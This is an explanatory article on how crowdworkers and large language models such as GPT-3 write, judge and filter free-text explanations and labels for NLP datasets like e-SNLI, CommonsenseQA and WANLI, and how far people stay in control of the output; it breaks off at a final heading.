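# Human judgment and AI-written explanations and labels in NLP research

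## Written explanations, labels and the annotators who produce them

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that builds systems for reading and producing human language. Most of these systems learn from examples that people have marked up by hand, and researchers test them against more such examples. This work came to include both choosing a category for a piece of text and writing a sentence or two on why that category fits. Crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online and pay by the piece, did much of both. Since about 2021, researchers have increasingly used large language models (LLMs), programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive, to choose the categories or write the explanations. People still judge, correct, spot-check or simply receive the output, and how much they decide varies greatly with the setup.

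One item consists of two sentences, "A dog carries an object in the snow" and "A dog is asleep in its dog house", and the question of whether the second is true, false, or neither, given the first. The recorded answer is "false". This answer is the item's label, the category somebody gave it. It is also called the gold label because researchers treat it as correct when they train or score a model. The item comes with a reason: "A dog cannot carry something while asleep." A reason like this, written in ordinary sentences, is a free-text explanation, which many papers call a rationale.

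The LLM GPT-3 wrote this perfectly good explanation in an experiment from *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021). People provided the label.

### Two tasks and their labels

The dog item is an example of natural language inference (NLI). The first sentence is the premise and the second is the hypothesis, and the task is to say whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Most early work on explanations uses the Stanford corpus SNLI. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built it with about 2,500 crowdworkers and describe it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Each worker saw the caption of a photo without the photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one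 definitely false. The label therefore came first, and the worker wrote a sentence to fit it. The corpus contains 570,152 sentence pairs.

Whether two sentences contradict each other can depend on whether they describe the same event or object. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both describe one sinking, but not if there were two boats. Similarly, a sentence about a dog asleep indoors may not contradict the caption if it describes a second dog. Asking workers to write about the scene in a single photo mostly settles this, because they can assume that the dog in the caption is the only one around.

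To check the labels, Bowman and colleagues then had four more workers label about a tenth of the pairs. With the label from the worker who wrote the sentence, each of these pairs had five votes, and a label became gold if it got at least three. All five workers agreed on 58% of these pairs. On 6.8% the majority chose a different label from the writer's, and on 2% no label got three votes. The other nine tenths, all training data, were labelled only by the worker who wrote the sentence.

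The second task is CommonsenseQA, a set of 12,247 multiple-choice questions that require everyday knowledge and come with no supporting passage. In *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) showed workers one concept, such as "river", and three others that a database of commonsense relations links to it in the same way, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". The workers wrote three questions, each with exactly one of the three linked concepts as its answer, and added two more wrong options to each question. Two other people then tried each question, and the researchers kept it if at least one of them answered correctly. The label is the correct option. People reached 88.9% accuracy, against 55.9% for the best model at the time. Ten of the 122 people who wrote questions produced more than 85% of them.

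### What the explanation writers did

Three crowd-written collections supply most of the explanations for these two tasks. e-SNLI covers the inference pairs; CoS-E and ECQA both cover CommonsenseQA.

For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) gave each worker the premise, the hypothesis and the label. The worker first highlighted the words that mattered most for the label, then wrote an explanation using at least half of them and some connecting words of their own. The explanation had to make sense to somebody who had not read the premise and hypothesis. The web page rejected explanations that were shorter than three words or copied the premise or hypothesis.

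Workers still managed to submit uninformative explanations, often by pasting both sentences into a template such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which is true of every neutral pair. Camburu and colleagues listed such templates, searched the whole collection for near matches, and had the matching 11% rewritten. They also graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand and put the error rate at 9.62%. The rate was by far the highest for entailment, at 19.55%. They blame the incentive to write little and the pairs themselves, since a hypothesis that nearly repeats the premise leaves little to explain.

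The paper reports that 6,325 workers wrote an average of 860 explanations each, which must be a misprint, since it would mean more than five million explanations. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a later thesis on the same collection, gives the average as 86. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 explanation datasets, cites the figure of 860 as a sign that too few people wrote too much. That concern still applies with the corrected average, because the standard deviation is 403, so a small number of people must have written far more than the rest.

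CoS-E had looser rules, which lowered the quality of its explanations. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, showed workers a question with its correct option and asked, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" The "predicted output" was the gold label, not a model's prediction. Workers highlighted words in the question and wrote at least four words of explanation. Only one worker explained each question. Rajani and colleagues filtered out some template explanations and conceded that many of the rest were noisy, but thought them good enough to train a model on.

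The best-known example of noise is the four-word explanation "rivers flow trough valleys" [sic]. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that it appears for 529 different questions, nearly 5% of the collection, and probably came from one worker.

In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022), Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues examined CoS-E more systematically. One of them sorted 1,221 of its explanations by whether they gave the answer away and whether they added background knowledge, and 88.45% added none. Some of these just named the answer ("discount shop retail shop"). Others didn't even name it, such as "This word is most relevant", given as the explanation of why someone would like a large house. *COPA-SSE* (2022), which describes a competing collection, reports that one reader of 1,200 CoS-E explanations had a similar impression and found only a small fraction acceptable.

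Aggarwal and colleagues released ECQA in 2021 to address this. Its writers explained why the right option is correct and why the others are wrong. For a question about the result of applying for a job, CoS-E has "being employed applying for job", while ECQA has "Applying for a job is followed by attending interview which results in being employed", plus a remark on the other options. Sun and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate explanations from both collections. By majority vote, 85.8% of the ECQA explanations added background knowledge, compared with 30.0% of those from CoS-E. (The crowdworkers rated CoS-E more favorably than the researchers did, on a smaller set of 120 questions.) *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) lists ECQA in place of CoS-E for the same reason. But when Sun and colleagues asked raters to choose between an ECQA explanation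 and a bare restatement of the question with the answers filled in, the raters wanted neither for 14 of 100 items.

Some of the trouble comes from carelessness and piece rates, and some comes from the task design, because these annotators were justifying labels that someone else had chosen. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that this only works if the annotator agrees with the label; one who doubts it produces "at best a hypothesis and at worst a guess". They recommend having the same person label and explain, or at least asking whether the person explaining agrees with the label.

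Such text is also hard to use as an answer key, because good explanations can share very few words with each other while a bad one shares many. Camburu and colleagues tried BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. One worker's explanation scored 22.51 against two other workers' explanations of the same pair. The team's first model scored 22.40, almost the same, although only about 35% of its explanations were correct even on items where it had the label right. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023) says that e-SNLI fails as a reliable benchmark, since researchers end up comparing 50 to 100 explanations by hand anyway.

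### Few-shot prompting

GPT-3 produced the dog explanation through few-shot prompting. Researchers give a model a handful of solved examples followed by one unsolved item, and the model continues the pattern without being retrained. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave GPT-3 between 8 and 24 inference pairs, each with its label and an explanation, followed by the dog pair with its label and an open "why?".

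The quality of the examples carries straight over. When they came from CoS-E, GPT-3 duly produced rivers that flow "trough" valleys.

Wiegreffe and colleagues deliberately put the label "false" in the prompt here, so GPT-3, like the e-SNLI writers, was explaining a label it had not chosen. They did so because, in pilot runs, they had found it hard to stop raters from marking an explanation down when the raters disagreed with its label. Even experts can write explanations that do not fit the label. In one of the examples that Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote for the prompt, the premise describes a red truck behind some horses, and the hypothesis is that the horses are growing suspicious of the speaker's apples. The label is "false", but the explanation, that a truck does not imply apples or suspicion, supports "neither".

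### When raters disagree

Once people rate explanations instead of writing them, a new question comes up: do the raters agree with one another? The usual measure in this literature is Krippendorff's alpha. It compares the disagreement that researchers observe, Dₒ, with the disagreement they would expect if the same ratings had landed on items at random, Dₑ:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Alpha is 1 when raters agree fully and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. An alpha of 0.3 means that raters disagree 70% as often as expected by chance. If yes-or-no ratings split evenly overall, two random ratings would differ half the time, so at an alpha of 0.3 two raters still differ on about 35% of items.

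Wiegreffe and colleagues got alphas between 0.2 and 0.5 in their first three comparisons, where crowdworkers picked the better of two explanations for the same item. They call this low to moderate and attribute it to the task's subjectivity. For inference labels, Bowman and colleagues report 0.70 on Fleiss's kappa, a similar measure that also corrects for chance. So people agree a good deal more on the label than on which explanation of it is better. Careless raters can produce the same alpha as careful raters with different standards, but only carelessness is a reason to replace raters.

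### Convincing, faithful, useful

The question "Is this a good explanation?" can mean several things, and people mistake answers to one for answers to another. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats plausibility, faithfulness and utility as separate dimensions of quality, each needing its own evaluation.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. The dog explanation does well here: sleeping dogs don't carry things.

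Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what caused the model's output. GPT-3 was given the label in the prompt, so it made no decision that the sentence about the dog could report. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because a rater would have to know how the model reached its answer, and anyone who knew that would not need the explanation. On this view, raters measure plausibility, whatever question they are asked. That seems right for ratings of a finished text. Tests of faithfulness have to be run on the model instead, for example by deleting the words that supposedly mattered from the input and seeing whether the output changes.

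An explanation has utility if it helps a reader do something, usually decide well. It can improve decisions without accurately describing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions get better, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg worry more about a judge who reads a convincing account of why a model predicts reoffending and wrongly takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

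The early datasets are good for studying plausibility but poor for studying utility. Raters can read an explanation beside its gold label and say whether it persuades them. But *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* notes that people don't need the answers to CommonsenseQA questions, so no real decision depends on them.

### Three people "in the loop"

In this literature, "human in the loop" covers at least three jobs, which give people very different amounts of control over what a system does.

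A "human in the loop" can be someone who supplies ratings from which a system learns. Wiegreffe and colleagues use the phrase this way for crowdworkers whose yes-or-no judgments of GPT-3's explanations trained a filter. The workers influenced what kinds of explanations the filter selects in general, but they don't review its choices for new items and so can't object to them.

A reviewer sees the particular output and can reject or change it before it enters a dataset. Wiegreffe and Marasović describe schemes in which workers judge draft explanations and throw out the bad ones, and they recommend letting workers edit the drafts as well. But the reviewer starts from an existing draft, and whoever set up the process chose which drafts to send and what the reviewer may do with them.

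The third job is deciding a case, as Jacovi and Goldberg's judge does, with the model's prediction and explanation serving only as advice. Performance should be measured by the quality of the decision, not by agreement with the model. Formal authority alone does not make someone the final decision-maker, since a judge who signs whatever the model proposes has decided very little. The three jobs are kept separate below, and "final decision-maker" means a person whose judgment settles the outcome and who can in practice depart from the model's proposal.

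## From writing explanations to judging them

GPT-3 first replaced crowdworkers as the writer in a neighbouring area, commonsense knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts about everyday causes and effects. Until 2021, people wrote the good ones by hand. ATOMIC, for example, stores each fact as an event, a relation and an inference, such as "X starts running" has the effect "X gets in shape". In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write 6.46 million such facts for an estimated $6,000. The comparable part of the human-written ATOMIC has about 609,000 facts and cost an estimated $40,000.

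Crowdworkers accepted 78.5% of a sample of GPT-3's facts, compared with 86.8% of the human-written facts. To close the gap, West and colleagues collected yes-or-no judgments on 10,000 of GPT-3's facts, one per fact, and trained a classifier to predict which facts people would accept. Discarding the lowest-scoring fifth of the facts raised acceptance to 88.4%. Keeping only the top 38% raised it to 96.4% and still left four times as many facts as the human-written graph contained. The classifier caught odd events, such as someone having "a fire in the bath", and facts whose halves clash, such as X being unable to find his shirt and wearing it as a result.

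In this method, known as overgenerate and filter, a model writes far more than anyone needs, and a classifier keeps what people would probably accept. West and colleagues call the people involved "small-scale evaluators" and, at one point, "high-level supervisors". The second title overstates their role, because each worker voted on single facts and the researchers decided how strict the classifier should be.

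Wiegreffe and colleagues applied the method to free-text explanations a few months later, and their paper is the clearest early statement of the change from writing explanations to judging them. They had an extra difficulty because a system that explains answers has to return something for every question, even when all its candidates are poor, whereas removing a bad fact from a knowledge graph does little harm.

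### How the pipeline works

Wiegreffe and colleagues still began by writing explanations themselves, for 115 training items, including some with gold labels that are somewhat hard to justify. For example, one CommonsenseQA question asks what people sometimes do when they find a good deal, and the gold answer is "fight each other". The researchers' explanation mentions Black Friday sales and limited stock.

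For each new item, they put a new random handful of these examples in the prompt, followed by the item and its gold label. GPT-3 then wrote five explanations. It wrote one by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at every step, and four by sampling, which can also pick less probable words, so the results vary.

Three crowdworkers then judged each explanation. Each worker saw a question, its gold label and all five explanations, and ticked the ones that adequately explained the answer, if any. For each of CommonsenseQA and SNLI, this produced roughly 19,000 votes on 6,200 explanations, covering about 1,250 items.

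The instructions narrowed what workers were judging. Workers had to pretend that the gold label was correct even if they disagreed with it. For CommonsenseQA, they couldn't see the other answer options, in case another one looked just as good. They also had to accept an explanation if any part of it was acceptable and sufficient, even if the rest was nonsense or rambling. A "yes" therefore means that the worker found a passable reason somewhere in the text for a label they may not believe.

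In the last step, Wiegreffe and colleagues used these votes to train a filter from T0-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters (GPT-3 has 175 billion). The filter receives the question, the gold label and one explanation, and outputs a probability that people would accept the explanation. The system returns the one of the five explanations with the highest probability.

They trained one version on a single randomly chosen vote per explanation, about 5,000 judgments per task, and another on the majority of three votes, which takes three times as many judgments. In testing, they applied a stricter standard than in training and counted an explanation as acceptable only if all three raters had said yes.

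### GPT-3 against the crowd

Before building the filter, Wiegreffe and colleagues checked whether GPT-3's explanations were worth filtering. They showed crowdworkers a question, its gold label and two explanations, one by GPT-3 and one from an existing dataset, and asked which was better. Each comparison covered 250 items, with three votes per item. The researchers ran the comparison once with dataset explanations as the examples in GPT-3's prompt and once with ones they had written themselves. They later repeated it with explanations the filter picked. The cells below give the percentage of votes for GPT-3, for a tie, and for the human-written explanation.

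| Human-written set | Dataset examples in the prompt | Researchers' examples in the prompt | Researchers' examples plus filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8 / 34.9 / 20.3 | 78.9 / 13.9 / 7.2 | 93.5 / 3.6 / 2.9 |
| ECQA | 34.4 / 12.9 / 52.7 | 45.7 / 9.7 / 44.5 | 70.1 / 10.0 / 19.9 |
| e-SNLI | 24.8 / 11.6 / 63.6 | 40.7 / 9.7 / 49.6 | 43.2 / 6.9 / 49.9 |

In their abstract, Wiegreffe and colleagues write that crowdworkers "often prefer" GPT-3's explanations to those in existing datasets. This is clearly true of CoS-E, whose noisy explanations were easy to beat. GPT-3 with the better prompt led ECQA by nine votes out of 750, which is a draw. It lost to e-SNLI with or without the filter. Four votes in ten may count as "often", but a reader of the abstract would probably expect GPT-3 to win more than one of the three comparisons before filtering.

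The body of the paper makes the more careful claim that GPT-3's explanation was at least as good as the human one more than half the time. For e-SNLI, the figure reaches 50.4% only when ties are counted. Workers could mark a tie as either "Both equally good" or "Both equally bad", and the published results combine the two, so some of the cases where GPT-3 was "at least as good" may be pairs of bad explanations.

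The ECQA result also makes GPT-3 look somewhat better than it should. The raters couldn't see the wrong options, so the part of an ECQA explanation that rules them out must have looked like a digression. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the options may have biased the ratings slightly against ECQA.

Separate ratings of each explanation fit this suspicion. On a scale from −1 to 1, raters scored ECQA explanations higher than GPT-3's for giving new information (0.6 vs. 0.1) and for supporting the answer (0.7 vs. 0.5). But they scored GPT-3's higher on overall acceptability (0.5 vs. 0.1), and often marked ECQA explanations as having too much information. These ratings are not enough to conclude that GPT-3 explained commonsense questions better than ECQA's writers did.

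Changing who wrote the examples had the biggest effect in the table. Replacing the dataset's explanations with the researchers' own raised GPT-3's share of the votes from 24.8% to 40.7% against e-SNLI, and from 44.8% to 78.9% against CoS-E. When Wiegreffe and colleagues compared GPT-3's two sets of outputs directly, raters preferred the set based on the researchers' examples in all three cases, by 79.6% to 6.9% for CoS-E and 42.4% to 30.8% for e-SNLI.

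So this is only partly a comparison between a machine and people. It sets crowdworkers on piece rates against GPT-3 imitating 115 explanations that NLP researchers wrote with care. Human writing still mattered a great deal, but there was much less of it, and the writers were experts with an interest in the outcome.

### Five tries and a filter

Wiegreffe and colleagues also counted how many explanations all three raters accepted, since an explanation can be better than one from CoS-E without being good. All three accepted 46.3% of the greedy explanations on CommonsenseQA and 31.5% on SNLI. The sampled explanations did worse individually, at 25.1% and 11.3%. But 79.5% of CommonsenseQA items and 51.2% of SNLI items had at least one explanation, out of five, that all three raters accepted.

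These percentages come from the paper's text. Its results tables give slightly different ceilings for the same quantity, 82.0% and 52.4%, probably because the tables cover the 250 test items for each task while the text's figures cover all the rated items. The text's figures match the vote counts in the appendix only if they cover all the rated items.

Wiegreffe and colleagues call the rise surprising, but most of it follows from having five tries. Suppose approval of one explanation had nothing to do with approval of the others for the same item. On CommonsenseQA, a greedy explanation fails 53.7% of the time and a sampled one 74.9% of the time, so the probability that all five fail is

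0.537 × 0.749⁴ ≈ 0.17

and about 83% of items would have at least one success. The same calculation for SNLI gives about 58%. The observed figures are a little lower than both, presumably because some items are hard to explain at all. Anyone who samples more explanations will raise this number, as long as raters accept one now and then.

How well the 2021 version of GPT-3 explained commonsense questions also depends quite a lot on whether a single dissenting vote is enough to reject an explanation. If two votes out of three are enough to accept one, greedy explanations pass 77.9% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 51.0% on SNLI, and at least one of five explanations passes for 97.7% and 79.5% of items, respectively.

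A good explanation among five is useful only if the system can find it. Without human votes, the obvious method is to take the explanation to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability, which is nearly always the greedy one. On the test items, this method picked a unanimously accepted explanation 52.0% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 32.0% on SNLI. The filter did so 59.9% and 38.7% of the time. With 250 test items per task, that is about 20 more good picks on CommonsenseQA and 17 more on SNLI.

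This is a modest improvement. When a unanimously acceptable explanation existed, the filter found one about three times in four. Overall, though, for 40% of CommonsenseQA items and 61% of SNLI items, it returned an explanation that at least one rater had rejected.

Collecting three votes per explanation instead of one helped only slightly. The version trained on single votes reached 57.4% and 38.5%, and Wiegreffe and colleagues say the gain may not justify tripling the number of votes.

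To find out what the filter had learned, the researchers trained another version on the explanation alone, without the question or label. It picked a good explanation 47.3% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 30.9% on SNLI, compared with 30.6% and 14.7% for random picks. By that measure, this version achieved well over half of the full filter's advantage over chance.

That result is less damning than it sounds, because many explanations repeat the question and the answer, and a reader can spot a false statement without knowing what it was meant to explain. But it suggests that the raters rewarded text that looked like a good explanation. Their ratings of individual qualities support this, since acceptability correlated most with grammar (0.31) and hardly at all with new information (0.05), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

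However, when the filter passed over the greedy explanation, raters judged the explanation it chose instead to be more informative and more relevant to the label, but less grammatical. On these CommonsenseQA items, the score for new information rose from 0.1 to 0.7, while grammar fell from 1.0 to 0.8. A filter trained only to select for well-formed sentences would have produced the opposite pattern. The votes evidently contained some information about substance, even though no single quality explains them well.

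### Why votes are cheap, and what they leave out

Wiegreffe and colleagues give three reasons to have crowdworkers judge explanations instead of writing them. Researchers can combine several people's votes into a more reliable label, and they can use agreement statistics to find careless workers. Votes are also faster and cheaper to collect than written explanations.

The first two reasons are strong. A researcher has to read two writers' explanations to compare them. Votes either match or don't, so a computer can compare thousands of them in a moment.

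The paper gives prices for judging explanations but not for writing them. Workers earned $0.20 for judging a page of five explanations, which took a median of 35 to 39 seconds in the first round. Three votes on one explanation therefore cost 12 cents, and the votes for training and validating the filter cost about $600 per task. The larger saving comes afterwards, because the trained filter can score any number of further explanations without further payment. West and colleagues estimated that a human-written fact cost 6 cents and a machine-written one a tenth of a cent.

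The same figures show that a worker spent seven or eight seconds on each explanation, including a share of the time spent reading the question. In that time, a worker could notice that a sentence was garbled or off-topic, but could not think much about whether a reason supported its label.

One SNLI item shows that a flawed explanation can pass both the filter and the raters. The premise describes an officer standing to the left of a large structure, the hypothesis is that an officer enjoys coffee in a shop, and the label is "contradiction". GPT-3's most probable explanation was that an officer in a black uniform and hat is "not necessarily" the one enjoying coffee, which is an argument for "neutral". The filter instead picked an explanation that being off to one side in a structure differs from "enjoying coffee in a shop", which all three raters had accepted. This explanation is better,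 but it wrongly places the officer inside the structure and does not explicitly state that he can't be in two places at once.

On roughly a fifth of CommonsenseQA items and half of SNLI items, none of GPT-3's five explanations satisfied all three raters. The raters could only accept or reject each explanation, so they couldn't supply a missing reason, which a person asked to write an explanation could have done in ten words. If GPT-3 tends to overlook a certain kind of reason, neither votes on its output nor a filter trained on those votes will supply it.

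Using agreement to find careless workers may also remove careful ones with unusual standards, since both can lower Krippendorff's alpha. When removing one person's votes raised alpha substantially, Wiegreffe and colleagues removed them and had somebody else rate the items. This makes the remaining raters look more united than the original crowd was. The qualifying exam also selected for agreement, because the researchers scored it against their own answers.

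Agreement stayed low even after this selection. Alpha for the yes-or-no votes ranged from 0.32 to 0.51, depending on the task and the batch. In the comparison of filtered GPT-3 explanations with ECQA, alpha was 0.05. GPT-3's explanations received 70.1% of those votes, so the overall preference is clear enough, but the raters hardly agreed on which explanation was better for any particular question.

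The SNLI votes for training and validation also came from just fourteen people. Wiegreffe and colleagues worried that the filter might have learned these people's tastes, so they had seven new workers rate the SNLI test explanations again. The filter still beat GPT-3's own probabilities, but by 3.4 percentage points instead of 6.7. They conclude that the filter does not overfit to specific annotators. That seems fair, though the new raters had passed the same kind of exam and came from the same five English-speaking countries.

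### Where the people are when the system runs

Before anyone uses the system, people set the gold labels, write the examples and cast the votes that train the filter. When a new question arrives, GPT-3 writes five explanations and the filter picks one, without a person approving it.

In the experiment, raters had already voted on all the test explanations, so the researchers could count the bad picks. In ordinary use, nobody would know which explanations belonged to the 40% or the 61%. A reviewer could check them, as workers did with individual machine-written items for WANLI, a 2022 inference dataset, but the main appeal of a filter is that it makes such review unnecessary.

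A system in real use would also lack the gold label and would have only its own prediction to use instead. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that GPT-3 explains answers it did not predict about as well as those it did. A filter trained on the judgments of people told to pretend the label was correct gives no protection against a wrong label. For such reasons, the researchers write that they "do not condone" using GPT-3's explanations in real-world deployment.

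### How people rate newer explanations

GPT-3 from 2021 is now a very old model, and even its grammar was good. By 2026, researchers had little need to defend their use of machine-written explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) justifies research on them by citing the limits of human annotation, including that annotators' judgments can be subjective and inconsistent. This is equally true of the people who rate the machine's text.

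The preference for fluent explanations persists. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) studied explanations of why an online review is fake or genuine. They first interviewed ten people about what makes a review look suspicious. The signs people named included too much detail, no mention of drawbacks and constant urging to buy. The researchers put these cues into a prompt for ChatGPT 5.0, which classified each review and gave reasons in the same terms. A second prompt told the model to turn the result into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language".

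They compared these texts with word highlighting, an older technique that colours the words with the most influence on a classifier's output. For each of six reviews, 166 online participants saw both kinds of explanation and compared them on six scales, from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (language much better). The scores favoured language on all six: 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust, 1.20 for decision support, 1.04 for persuasiveness and 0.83 for lower mental effort.

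The six wins are weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because most of the scales seem to have measured one general impression. Scores for satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, and those for trust and decision support at 0.96. Naveed and colleagues report this and warn against reading much into the order of the scores. The general impression was still clearly favourable. Participants called the highlighting confusing or arbitrary, which is understandable, since fake and genuine reviews use much the same words and highlighting a word doesn't explain why it was marked.

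The "trust" and "decision support" scores need more caution. ChatGPT had classified every review in the study correctly, so participants never saw a convincing explanation of a wrong answer. The researchers also did not measure whether anyone became better at spotting fake reviews. They designed the prompt to match how people reason about reviews, not to reproduce how the classifier worked, and they did not test faithfulness. The highlighting came from a different classifier. The researchers showed that people like reasons in plain language, especially reasons that other people have already said they find persuasive.

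*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) examined explanations from recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users. It found that human raters favoured a type of explanation whose claims about the user's preferences and the system's workings could not be factually correct. They also rated longer explanations more highly, with a correlation of 0.458 between word count and rating. This doesn't prove that people reward padding, because longer explanations may contain more useful information. But the raters weren't checking the claims, and in most cases they had no way to.

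More detailed instructions can reverse the verdict on length. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau et al., 2025) borrows the idea of a marking rubric from schools. Evaluators answer yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the explanation states a choice and a reason for it. They then check six qualities: grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. An explanation that fails any of these counts as bad, however good its reason is. When evaluators applied the rubric to explanations by people and six LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the LLMs lost marks mainly for wordiness and rarely for word choice or cohesion.

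Part of this result comes from the rubric, since one "no" on conciseness is enough to fail an explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues told their raters to accept a rambling text if some part of it was sufficient, so a long-winded explanation with a sound reason in the middle would pass their test but fail the rubric. Percentages of "acceptable" or "good" explanations from different studies are therefore comparable only if the instructions are, and the people who write the instructions have much of the influence over them that the raters seem to have.

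In the rubric study, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues also used an LLM for much of the judging. Of the roughly 26,000 explanations in the collection, two people and the LLM rated 920, and the LLM alone rated another 4,140.

Overgeneration has become harder to avoid. *EVADE* (2025) describes LLMs that wrote explanations for nearly every possible label of an inference pair, while human annotators explained far fewer labels, in about 14 words each. When a person explains "neutral", it usually means that somebody thought the label was reasonable. But if a model explains all three labels, the existence of an explanation is no longer evidence for the label, so the *EVADE* framework adds a validation step to separate the valid explanations from the rest.

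One way to sort explanations is to compare them with human-written ones, and LLMs do fairly well on this comparison. In *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026), a study of commonsense reasoning about images and text, 70.8% of LLM-written explanations reached better than moderate agreement with human-written ones. The figure was 71.6% for a set that also included human explanations expanded by a model, so a human draft made almost no difference on this measure. However, agreement with a person is not quite the same as quality, because an explanation can differ from the human one by being wrong or by giving a better reason.

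Some evaluations have dropped human-written text. Sun, in the 2026 work that separates plausibility from faithfulness, had twelve people read machine-written explanations of 40 fact-checked claims, with three explanations per claim, each produced by a different method. The participants ranked each set of three by helpfulness, coverage, lack of repetition, consistency and overall quality. Ranking is a sensible way to find the best method, but it can't show whether even the best explanation was good enough to use, and the participants had no human explanation to compare it with.

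## People reviewing text and labels drafted by a model

The people who rated GPT-3's explanations could accept or reject them but not edit them. In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) let crowdworkers edit or discard what GPT-3 had written and had them choose the label.

The workers reviewed new sentence pairs for natural language inference. Crowdworkers who write such pairs quickly and in bulk tend to repeat a few patterns, and a model trained on their pairs can learn those patterns instead of the task. Liu and colleagues hoped that GPT-3 would write more varied pairs and that people would be more useful as reviewers than as writers.

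### How GPT-3 wrote the pairs

Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model than GPT-3, on MultiNLI, an inference dataset of about 393,000 pairs covering many kinds of text. They then selected the quarter of pairs for which the probability RoBERTa gave to the correct label varied most during training. Earlier research had found that training on such pairs makes models more robust. They matched each selected pair with four others that had the same label and similar representations in RoBERTa.

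The five pairs in a group often shared a pattern of reasoning. One group, about parts of a whole, included the premise "5 percent probability that each part will be defect free" and the hypothesis "Each part has a 95 percent chance of having a defect". GPT-3 received the five pairs and an instruction to write another pair with the same relationship. It wrote "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied".

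GPT-3 produced 372,404 pairs for $678. More than a fifth of them just had the same sentence twice. After removing these and other obvious failures, Liu and colleagues scored each remaining pair *x* by how much RoBERTa would probably have wavered on it:

σ(x) = max over labels y of SDₑ[ pₑ(y | x) ]

Here pₑ(y | x) is the probability of label y according to the copy of RoBERTa saved after the e-th pass through the training data, and SDₑ is the standard deviation across those copies. A high score means the probability of at least one label varies widely between copies. Liu and colleagues kept the higher-scoring half, with equal numbers of pairs for each intended label.

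The filter for GPT-3's explanations predicted which ones people would accept. This filter instead selected pairs that were hard for a model. A pair can be hard because it is interesting or because it makes no sense, and the reviewers had to decide which was the case.

### What the reviewers decided

Each worker saw two text boxes with GPT-3's premise and hypothesis already filled in. The three inference labels, in plain words, and an option to discard the pair appeared below the boxes. The page did not show the intended label. Workers earned 12 cents per pair, and the median hourly rate was $22.72, which implies about 19 seconds per pair.

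Workers had instructions to change as little as possible and preserve the meaning. Typical edits corrected a tense, for example by saying that violence "has declined" instead of "will decline", or replaced a pronoun to make clear who or what a sentence was about.

Two workers reviewed each of 118,724 pairs. Liu and colleagues dropped a pair if either worker discarded it, but kept an edit only if both had edited the pair. If the workers left the text unchanged but chose different labels, the researchers picked one at random. The final dataset has 107,885 pairs, of which 3.54% contain an edit.

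That figure understates how often workers edited, because it leaves out edits that only one of the two made. Liu and colleagues used this strict rule because many edits made the pairs much simpler and brought back the habits they had hoped to avoid by using GPT-3. Still, the rule let a single worker remove a pair but not improve it unless the other worker edited it too.

Workers had far more influence over the labels. About a third of the pairs that passed the filter were supposed to be contradictions, which would be roughly 40,000 of those under review. Workers labeled only about 16,000 pairs as contradictions, or 15% of the final dataset. Liu and colleagues think GPT-3 struggled to write contradictions because it had learned from mostly coherent text. The workers couldn't have been confirming the intended labels, since they didn't know them.

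The workers also often disagreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.60 for pairs that both workers left unedited. Two of the researchers relabelled 80 of the disputed pairs and agreed with each other on only 49%, so a third vote would not have settled much. In one disputed pair, the premise is that violent crime has dropped by "almost half" and the hypothesis is that it has not dropped by half. One worker chose entailment, which is right if "almost half" means "not half", and the other chose contradiction, which is right if it means "basically half".

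### What training on WANLI gained

RoBERTa scored higher when trained on WANLI than on MultiNLI on all eight test sets from other sources, although WANLI is about a quarter of the size. Accuracy rose from 78.1% to 89.3% on HANS, which tests whether a model predicts entailment just because two sentences share words. It rose from 32.4% to 41.1% on Adversarial NLI, whose pairs people wrote to fool models. Accuracy fell by about ten points on MultiNLI's own test examples.

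These large gains reflect the effect of the whole procedure. Liu and colleagues could not afford to build more versions of the dataset with one step left out, so the results don't show how much the reviewers contributed. GPT-3's pairs might have been nearly as useful with RoBERTa's labels, or much less useful.

Reviewers also could not catch some faults. The United States accounts for 46% of the places mentioned in WANLI, compared with 26% in MultiNLI, but a worker who sees one pair at a time has no reason to object to a sentence because it mentions Chicago.

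### Showing people the model's label

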